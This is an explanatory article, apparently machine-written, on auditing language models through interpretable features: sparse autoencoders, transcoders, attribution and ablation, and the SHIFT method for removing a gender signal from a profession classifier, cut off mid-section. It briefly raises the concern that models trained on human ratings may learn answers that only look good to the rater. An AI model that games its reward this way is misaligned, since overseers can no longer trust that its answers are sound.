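# Auditing a Foundation Model from Its Interpretable Features

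## What a feature is and how an audit can start from one

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, in language, images, biology or another field. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, without recording what any of them is for. Tests show what the model outputs on the inputs that someone thought to try, but not how it computes those outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of that computation. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a small network that researchers train on a model's internal states to rewrite each state as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features. Many features match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness or a bug in code. An auditor can ask what activates a feature, what it changes later in the computation, and whether altering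 it changes the model's answer.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The values that a model computes on one particular input are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Each layer reads the vector at a token position and adds its own output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

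$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers added. An auditor can therefore separate that sum into its terms.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head scores the earlier positions, then copies information from the high-scoring ones into the current position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which a model has to connect "plays" with "Jordan" to make sense of the verb. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple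 nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that might come next.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

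Inspecting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. This works if few of the features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks.

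*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons have to store three colours. Red gets the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron takes the value 1 for red and $-\tfrac12$ for either green or blue, so it has no single meaning. Taking the dot product of the stored vector with each arrow and applying ReLU reads the colours back. Pure red gives 1 for red and $-\tfrac12$ for the other two, and ReLU sets the negatives to 0. Full red and full green together give $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the readout has the right two colours at half strength. All three at full strength cancel to $(0, 0)$, which makes white indistinguishable from black. With at most two colours present, the two numbers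 determine the colour uniquely.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn such arrangements in training. Networks with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time. They stored four, as two opposite pairs, when the features were absent 80% of the time, and all five, as a pentagon, at 90%. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have room for far more features.

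They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, come somewhat closer with a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Its MLPs are very wide but allow only eight active neurons at a time, and the neurons have fairly clean meanings. When the researchers compressed one of these MLPs into an ordinary dense one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. This is superposition in a model of natural language, but the model is small and the researchers imposed the compression themselves.

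### Splitting an activation into features

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, a suitable network might recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It takes an activation vector $x$ and splits it as follows:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on this input, which is zero for nearly all features. The bias $b$ is the same for every input. The error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An encoder computes each activation as $f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, and a decoder holds the directions. With directions of length one, training minimises

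$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, that is, $x$ without the error. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity and so pushes the network to use few features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. This penalty has a known side effect: it makes active features look weaker than they are. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe common alternatives. TopK keeps a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature counts as off.

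SAEs vary widely in size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. The largest had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% as error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report errors of 1 to 15% for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They include the error as a separate node in their calculations, so an auditor can see how much of a behaviour depends on the unexplained part.

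A dictionary can also miss concepts that the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. An auditor's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Why tracing calls for a transcoder

An SAE describes a state, but tracing causes also requires knowing how a layer turned an earlier state into a later one. The MLP makes this difficult. An SAE feature before the MLP spreads over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on a later feature depends on which neurons the rest of the input has activated. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a test on one prompt that shows a feature for Polish surnames driving a later feature. That test cannot establish whether English surnames also drive the later feature, or whether the later feature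 stays inactive on other prompts where the Polish feature is active.

A transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, with a sparse layer of features in between. Its loss has the same two parts as an SAE's, except that the target of the reconstruction is now $\text{MLP}(x)$. Every feature has an encoder vector $e$, with which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector $d$, with which it writes. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is then

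$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on weights, so it is the same for every prompt. To trace upstream, the auditor computes this product for all earlier features, keeps the features with the largest products, and repeats the calculation for each of them until reaching the input tokens. A similar formula extends the trace through attention heads, but it takes each head's scores on the prompt as given, so the auditor cannot learn from the trace why a head attended where it did.

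Because the transcoder stands in for the MLP, the trace describes the model only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP well. Korznikov and colleagues checked this against known neurons in their sparse model. The vectors that a transcoder's features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest true ones (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.47 for an SAE trained on the MLP's output. The transcoder did clearly better but was still some way from recovering the true vectors, even though both networks had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which no auditor of an ordinary model knows. Transcoder features do not seem harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, 41 of 50 transcoder features had an interpretable pattern, against 38 of 50 SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025)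 lists as a drawback that a transcoder has to imitate a particular component, while an SAE can train on the residual stream directly. A cross-layer transcoder extends the method by letting each feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

### How features get their names

Training yields a numbered list of features without names. The usual way to name a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they share. For feature 31164353 in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, nearly all such passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The weights can also help identify a feature. Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the matrix that produces the logits gives the output tokens that the feature promotes. Multiplying the encoder vector by the token embeddings gives the input tokens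 that activate it. From the weights alone, Dunefsky and colleagues got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" for one feature in GPT-2 small, and identified it as a feature for surnames, mostly Polish.

Because there are millions of features, language models name most of them. One model reads passages and writes a description of the feature, and another predicts from the description alone where the feature will be active in new text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a careful version of this protocol, in which the describing model sees passages from every level of activity as well as the strongest ones. The test mixes up to 50 active passages with 50 inactive ones, and a harder variant uses inactive passages in which a feature with a similar direction is active. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, a vague label such as "geography" is enough to tell active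 passages from random text, but it works much less well when the inactive passages are about Alcatraz.

A feature's name is a hypothesis, and sometimes it needs several revisions. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in English prose, but it did fire on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so "typo in code" was too narrow. They settled on errors in code, without claiming that the feature covers every kind of error. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that activity alone does not show what caused it, because the token on which a feature is active is often different from the earlier tokens that made it active. Even a description that predicts activity perfectly would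 not prove that the model computes with the feature as a unit, and some researchers doubt that it does.

### From a feature to an audit

An audit tests a specific claim about what a model computes. One such claim is that the model answers a question about a state capital by first identifying the state, which implies what should happen when someone removes the model's representation of the state. The claim that a model has a deception feature is hardly specific enough, since any model trained on novels will probably have one.

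The auditor chooses a starting feature and traces it upstream to what activates it or downstream to what it affects. The auditor then intervenes on the feature while the model runs and compares the result with the one expected from the claim being tested. If the two differ, the auditor must revise the feature's name, the trace or the claim, and start again.

Templeton and colleagues did a short version of this on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet completes with "Sacramento". The features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. To test whether these features matter for any question about Bryant, the researchers asked instead about his team's biggest rival, where the answer is Boston. The Kobe Bryant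 and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This is decent evidence that the model uses California for the capital question in particular. The researchers had a dictionary for only one layer, so they could not show which of these features influence which others. They also call the example somewhat cherry-picked, because other comparison tokens brought up general trivia and geography features.

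There are three common ways to choose the starting feature. The first is to start with a concept, then search the feature labels for it or write prompts about it and see which features become active. This depends on the dictionary containing the feature and on its label being right. It can also lead auditors to mistake activity for importance. On the Bryant prompt, for example, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity and the California feature 97th.

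Model diffing is a more natural approach when the auditor is worried about what a round of training did. The auditor compares the model's features before and after that training and starts from those that changed most, without having to guess the concept in advance. But the auditor needs access to the earlier model, and many of the changes will be unrelated to the behaviour in question.

To explain a particular output, an auditor can rank features by their attribution to it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compare this with picking features whose activity correlates with a behaviour. On held-out prompts, removing the features picked by attribution changed the output more. They illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", an example they selected after the main analysis. Removing the feature that a correlational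 method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.35 to 0.40.

### Attribution, ablation and steering

Attribution estimates a feature's effect on the output from the gradient, which is how much the output would change for a tiny change in the activations. The auditor takes the part of the gradient that lies along the feature's direction and multiplies it by the feature's activation, assuming the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. A single backward pass covers every feature, which is why people use attribution on dictionaries with millions of entries. Ablation sets the feature to zero, or to its average, and runs the model again to measure the new output. It needs a separate run for each feature but requires no assumption about the gradient.

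Attribution and ablation can disagree badly. Suppose an output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat, and the feature is at 3 on a given prompt. The slope at 3 is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero, yet removing the feature would remove the whole effect. In practice, attribution usually estimates ablation effects reasonably well. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the two in their case studies. On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Across four pairs of a model and an SAE, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97% of the cases where there was any effect. Marks and colleagues found that attribution underestimated effects in the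 earliest layers, so they sum slopes at ten points between the feature's original and ablated values instead of using one. A sensible routine is to rank features by attribution and then ablate the ones the conclusion depends on.

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the model's activations, or holding the feature at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the direction can make the model talk about bridges, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the direction for any ordinary answer, because no ordinary input drives the feature that high.

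Any of these edits should leave the error term in place. If the auditor replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, the error term is removed too, and the measured change combines the effect of removing it with the effect of editing the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference between the new and old feature values to the original activation.

Even a clean ablation measures the behavior of a modified model, so applying the result to the unmodified model requires further argument. If two pathways do the same job, removing a feature that the model uses may change nothing. An intervention can also change the output through a mechanism that the unmodified model was not using. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and others, in which copying activity along a chosen direction from one prompt into another changes the answer through a pathway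 that was dormant before the edit.

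## Finding and removing an unintended signal in a text classifier

A classifier can do well in training by using a signal that its developers did not intend. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor a man, a model trained to recognise professions from biographies can use gender instead, and no test on similar data will reveal this. The usual remedies need labelled examples that separate the two signals, such as biographies of male nurses, but sometimes nobody has them. Marks and colleagues worry in particular about language models trained on people's ratings of their answers, because a good answer and one that only looks good to the rater may receive the same reward.

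Marks and colleagues published a method in March 2024 that lets an auditor examine the classifier's features instead of collecting new examples. The auditor builds a feature circuit, a graph of the features and error terms that most affect an output, then reads it and removes the features that should not be there. Earlier research on circuits mostly used attention heads or whole MLPs as units, which mix meanings much as neurons do. The first version covered only Pythia-70M, and the version they presented at a conference in 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B, a much larger open model from Google.

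### The indirect effect of a feature

The method is easiest to follow on a grammar task. After "The teacher", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". A single number, the metric, captures this preference:

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

The metric is negative when the model gives "is" the higher probability. Other tasks need other metrics. Any number that depends on the model's output can be used, such as the difference in log probability between two whole completions.

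To find out how much one feature contributes, the auditor runs the model on "The teacher" (the clean prompt) but sets the feature to the activation it has on "The teachers" (the patch prompt). The change in the metric is the feature's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" means the auditor sets the activation directly and lets everything after it adjust. If a prompt has no natural partner, the auditor sets the feature to zero instead, so the indirect effect is the result of an ordinary ablation.

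For Pythia-70M, the researchers trained 19 SAEs, one for the token embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. That comes to hundreds of thousands of features, too many for a separate run each, so they estimate the effects from gradients. The cheaper estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of the metric on the clean prompt by the change in the feature:

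$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. Integrated gradients is more accurate. It averages the slope over $N = 10$ points between the two activations:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}$$

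Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers". With the rest of the prompt unchanged, suppose the metric depends on the activation $a$ as $m = -2 + 0.2a + 0.2a^2$. At $a = 0$ the metric is $-2$, which makes "is" about seven times as likely as "are". At $a = 4$ it is $+2$, and the odds reverse. The true indirect effect is the change in the metric, 4.

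The slope at $a = 0$ is 0.2, so attribution patching gives $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, a fifth of the true effect. Integrated gradients takes the slope at $a = 4, 3.6, 3.2, \dots, 0.4$. These slopes average 1.08, so the estimate is $1.08 \times 4 = 4.32$. This is slightly too high because the ten points include the patch end of the range but not the clean end.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Integrated gradients largely fixed the underestimates that attribution patching gives in the earliest layers, but it takes more computing time. Features that feed into one another cannot share a pass, so the time grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model.

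### From effects to a graph

Gradients with respect to features exist only if the features are part of the computation. While the model runs, the researchers therefore replace each activation vector with its SAE decomposition, including the error. The sum equals the original vector, so the model's output does not change. But each feature is now a variable, and the metric's slope with respect to it is the gradient along the feature's direction ($\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$). The error is also a variable, and its estimated effect is the gradient multiplied by the change in the error vector between the two prompts.

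The next step is to average each node's estimated effect over many prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Using the absolute value keeps nodes that push the model towards the wrong answer, which an auditor will also want to see. If all the prompts follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes, so a plural feature on the subject of a sentence is separate from the same feature on another noun. For free text, where positions do not correspond across prompts, the researchers sum a feature's effects over all positions.

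Edges need more care, because an upstream node $u$ can affect a downstream node $d$ both directly and through other nodes in between. The weight of an edge should contain only the direct part. So the researchers ask what value $d$ would take if $u$ had its patch value while every intermediate node kept its clean value, and how much the metric would then change. The estimate is a product of two slopes and a difference:

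$$\nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_{u}^{\text{direct}} d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If $u$ rises by 3 between the prompts, $d$ rises directly by 0.5 for each unit of $u$, and the metric rises by 0.2 for each unit of $d$, then the edge from $u$ to $d$ has weight $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 0.3$. A second threshold, usually a tenth of the one for nodes, removes the weak edges. Both slopes come from the clean prompt only, a weakness that integrated gradients corrects for nodes but not for edges, so a circuit's edges are probably less reliable than its list of nodes.

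### How well the circuits account for grammar

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. In the simplest, the model has to choose "is" or "are" after "The parents". In "The athlete that the managers", the next verb has to agree with "managers", the noun just before it. The other two kinds put words between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". In the last example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete" although "managers" is nearer.

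Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is enough for the task. The researchers set every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average value at that position, run the model on new sentence pairs, and compare the resulting metric with that of the full model $M$ and with that of a model in which every node is at its average, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

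A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the averages. Completeness measures whether the circuit leaves anything out. It is the faithfulness of everything except the circuit, so the ideal is 0.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance. When the researchers ran the same procedure on neurons instead of features, about 1,500 neurons accounted for half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figures were about 500 nodes and about 50,000 neurons. Removing a few nodes of the feature circuit destroyed performance on the task, whereas the researchers had to remove hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B to get the same effect.

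These comparisons somewhat favor the feature circuits, because some of the 100 nodes are error terms. An error term is a whole vector with hundreds of numbers, while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without the errors. Removing the attention and MLP errors moderately reduced the model's performance. Removing the residual-stream errors severely reduced it, and adding more features did not restore it. But the model also failed when all the errors were kept and a few key features were removed. So the features are necessary for the task, but they are not sufficient without the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

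The scores also exclude the first third of the model. In Pythia-70M, the researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards. Early features mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit, so the early part of the circuit was unlikely to generalize. This choice is reasonable for a study of grammar, but it leaves a gap in an audit because the early layers connect a trace to the actual input.

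The researchers read the circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" by hand. Its nodes suggest a sensible procedure for choosing the next verb. Some features are active on singular or plural nouns and immediately promote matching verbs. Others mark the start and end of the clause about the managers. At the end of that clause, attention carries the information that "athlete" is singular to the position where the model chooses the verb. Gemma-2-2B has additional features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is plural. In both models, this circuit shared over 85% of its features with the one for phrases like "near the cars", so the models handle the two constructions in much the same way.

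However, the Pythia circuit, with 86 nodes, and the Gemma circuit, with 223, each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The researchers set the threshold high to keep the number of features manageable for a human reader. The figure of under 100 nodes for most of the performance is an average over the four sentence types, so a single type can do much worse. The procedure the researchers describe may well be right, but it is based on nodes that reproduce only about a fifth of the behaviour.

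### SHIFT: removing what a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues wanted to change the profession classifier's behaviour, not just describe it as they had with the grammar circuits, so they added an editing step and called the whole procedure Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, or SHIFT. They built two sets of biographies from Bias in Bios, a public dataset labelled by profession and gender. The ambiguous set has only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The balanced set, used for testing, has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

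The classifier is a linear model whose input is a language model's residual stream at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. In Pythia-70M, that layer is the second to last. After the Pythia-70M classifier was trained on the ambiguous set, its answers on balanced data matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

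SHIFT then takes four steps:

1. Compute a feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, using ablation to zero because the biographies do not come in pairs.
2. Look at each feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous set, with those features still at zero.

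The researchers looked up each of the 67 features in the Pythia-70M circuit on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes. One attention feature was active on words about women in biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept a residual-stream feature active on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. That count alone is strong evidence against the claim that the classifier recognises professions, and the researchers obtained it without using biographies of male nurses or female professors.

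People can make such judgements only if they can understand the features. In a separate test, raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100. The 30 features that mattered most to this classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most important neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to understand.

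The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 in the gender columns. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender | Gemma-2-2B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
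| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

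The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never uses. With retraining, SHIFT matched the oracle's profession accuracy in both models and came within three points of its worst-group accuracy. Profession and gender were still completely confounded in the training data, but retraining did not bring the bias back because the linear classifier could no longer use most of the features that carried gender.

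Ablation alone produced most of the improvement in Pythia-70M. In Gemma-2-2B, it removed the dependence on gender but also damaged the recognition of professions, and most of the improvement came from retraining. Before retraining, SHIFT did worse in Gemma-2-2B than the concept bottleneck, a simpler method in which the classifier uses only the similarity between a biography's representation and those of 20 words such as "patient", "clinic" and "tenure". The concept bottleneck requires someone to list the words that should matter in advance, whereas SHIFT relies on someone recognising what should not matter when they see it.

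Removing random features had no effect, so the choice of features matters. The human judges chose well compared with a label-based selection, in which the researchers removed the same number of features but picked those that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. For Pythia-70M, the human choice tied with this selection on profession accuracy and beat it by 13 points on the worst group. For Gemma-2-2B, it was a few points behind. Using the same labels to choose neurons instead of features worked far worse and left the Gemma classifier more biased than before, since the neurons that carry gender information also help to recognise professions.

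For Gemma-2-2B, many layers gave equally good classifiers on the ambiguous data, and the researchers used the balanced set to pick the layer where the original classifier generalised worst. They were open about doing this to leave room for improvement, but it exaggerates how bad the starting point was. They also left in place some Gemma features that are active mainly on the marker that opens every text. These features can have large effects, but nobody could interpret them well enough to judge them. After the ablation, the Pythia classifier's answers still matched gender 54.0% of the time, so a little of the signal survived, perhaps in the error terms or in features below the threshold.

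The larger reservation is that SHIFT relies on human judgment. Marks and colleagues point out that the procedure does not require anyone to know the unintended signal ahead of time, but they had built the dataset themselves and knew that gender was the problem. An auditor with no such suspicion would have to decide, feature by feature, what belongs to the task, and two auditors might decide differently. Gender and profession are also unusually easy to tell apart. It would be much harder to decide, for example, whether a feature for formal writing belongs in a classifier of scientific quality.

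### Whether the task needed features at all

*Sparse Feature Circuits* presents the classifier as evidence that SAEs are useful in practice. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too simple to show this. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia-70M, 10 come from the dictionary for the token embeddings. The model has not yet combined information from different tokens at the embeddings, so these features can only reflect single tokens such as "she". Removing only those 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

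The post also reports results without SAEs. An ordinary classifier trained on layer 1 of Pythia-70M, after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, the same method reached only 86.5% overall, so SHIFT kept an advantage there. But a classifier that used only the token embeddings of a different model reached 92.7%, so the task hardly requires a language model.

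These results seriously weaken the experiment's case for SAEs. An auditor who already suspects that the classifier uses gender can get the same benefit by deleting a few words, with almost no effort. The circuit could still help an auditor form that suspicion, but looking at the training data would have been enough here. The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, but calls for tests on concepts for which no list of words exists, such as separating correctness from flattery in a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training). It identified no such test at the time, although it described some follow-ups on more complex datasets as promising.

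### What later work has done with SHIFT

Most of the follow-up research uses SHIFT to compare SAEs with one another, which means taking the human out. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes an automated version for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Researchers train a small classifier to predict the unwanted signal, such as gender, and rank features by their attribution to it. A language model can then discard features that don't look relevant to that signal, in place of a person. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

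$$S = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{A^* - A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_1$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A^*$ is the accuracy of an oracle. For the original results without retraining, the formula gives $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ for Pythia-70M and 0.30 for Gemma-2-2B.

Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so judging features makes only a modest difference to how SAEs compare. The human judge in SHIFT is still useful, because the automated version starts from gender labels, which SHIFT was meant to do without. The automated version measures how cleanly a dictionary separates two known concepts, which gives little evidence of whether an auditor would notice an unknown one.

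*SAEBench* (2025) included the automated test in a standard set of benchmarks and added Amazon product reviews to the biographies. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the test to assess combinations of SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) addressed the problem of error terms more directly. It reran SHIFT on the biographies with SAEs specialised in rare concepts, again selecting features automatically. The resulting circuits contained features that explained some of what a general-purpose SAE had left in its error nodes. Better SAEs can therefore shrink the uninterpretable part of a circuit, at least for a domain chosen in advance.

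A profession classifier should ignore gender, but removing every trace of gender from a general language model would be a mistake, because the model must still recognise "Maria" as usually a woman's name. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025; Mueller also co-authored the original work) examined whether one can remove a stereotype and keep this ability. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating features with high attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising the demographics of names. For stereotypes about education, features chosen by correlation worked better. Guo and colleagues had found that attribution worked better on their prompts, so the best way to choose features seems to depend on the task.

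### Circuits for behaviour that nobody specified

SHIFT and the grammar tests both begin with a task someone chose, but Marks and colleagues also tried finding tasks automatically from data. They ran Pythia-70M on The Pile, a large collection of text, and kept the places where the model predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence, except where it could copy a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. They represented each remaining place with a vector describing what the model was doing there, such as its feature activations or the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. They then clustered similar vectors, in runs of 8,192 or 100,000 samples, and computed a feature circuit for each cluster. This produced thousands of circuits with almost no human input.

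Many of the groups correspond to something recognisable. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence, such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3". The circuit showed that what seems to be one skill has two components. Some features promote the successor of whatever number or letter came before. Others are very narrow and are active only where a particular number followed the same word earlier in the text. Together they turn "3" into "4". Another group contains places where the next word is "to", as in "asked us to". There the model has one mechanism for verbs and adjectives that can take "to" immediately and another for the objects that come between a verb and "to".

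Such a search might help an auditor find behaviour that nobody thought to test. So far it has produced thousands of candidate circuits. Marks and colleagues published them without labels for most of their features, and they describe evaluating the circuits as an open problem. A person had to judge 67 features to audit one small classifier, and no one has done that for these thousands of circuits.

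## Tracing one answer through a language model with attribution graphs

Marks and colleagues' circuits describe how a model handles a kind of task, averaged over many prompts. But an auditor often needs to explain a single output, such as one wrong answer or one refusal. Anthropic published a method for this in two papers in March 2025. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt, how much each contributed to the others, and how they led to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. Other researchers have since adapted the method to image models.

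### Features that write to many layers

If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, each layer's transcoder has its own feature for it, and a trace has to pass through all of them. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this repetition because one feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer.

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The features that read at layer $\ell$ have the activations

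$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

The CLT's estimate of an MLP output adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

At layer 3, for example, the sum has three terms, for the features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. Training adjusts all layers together to minimise

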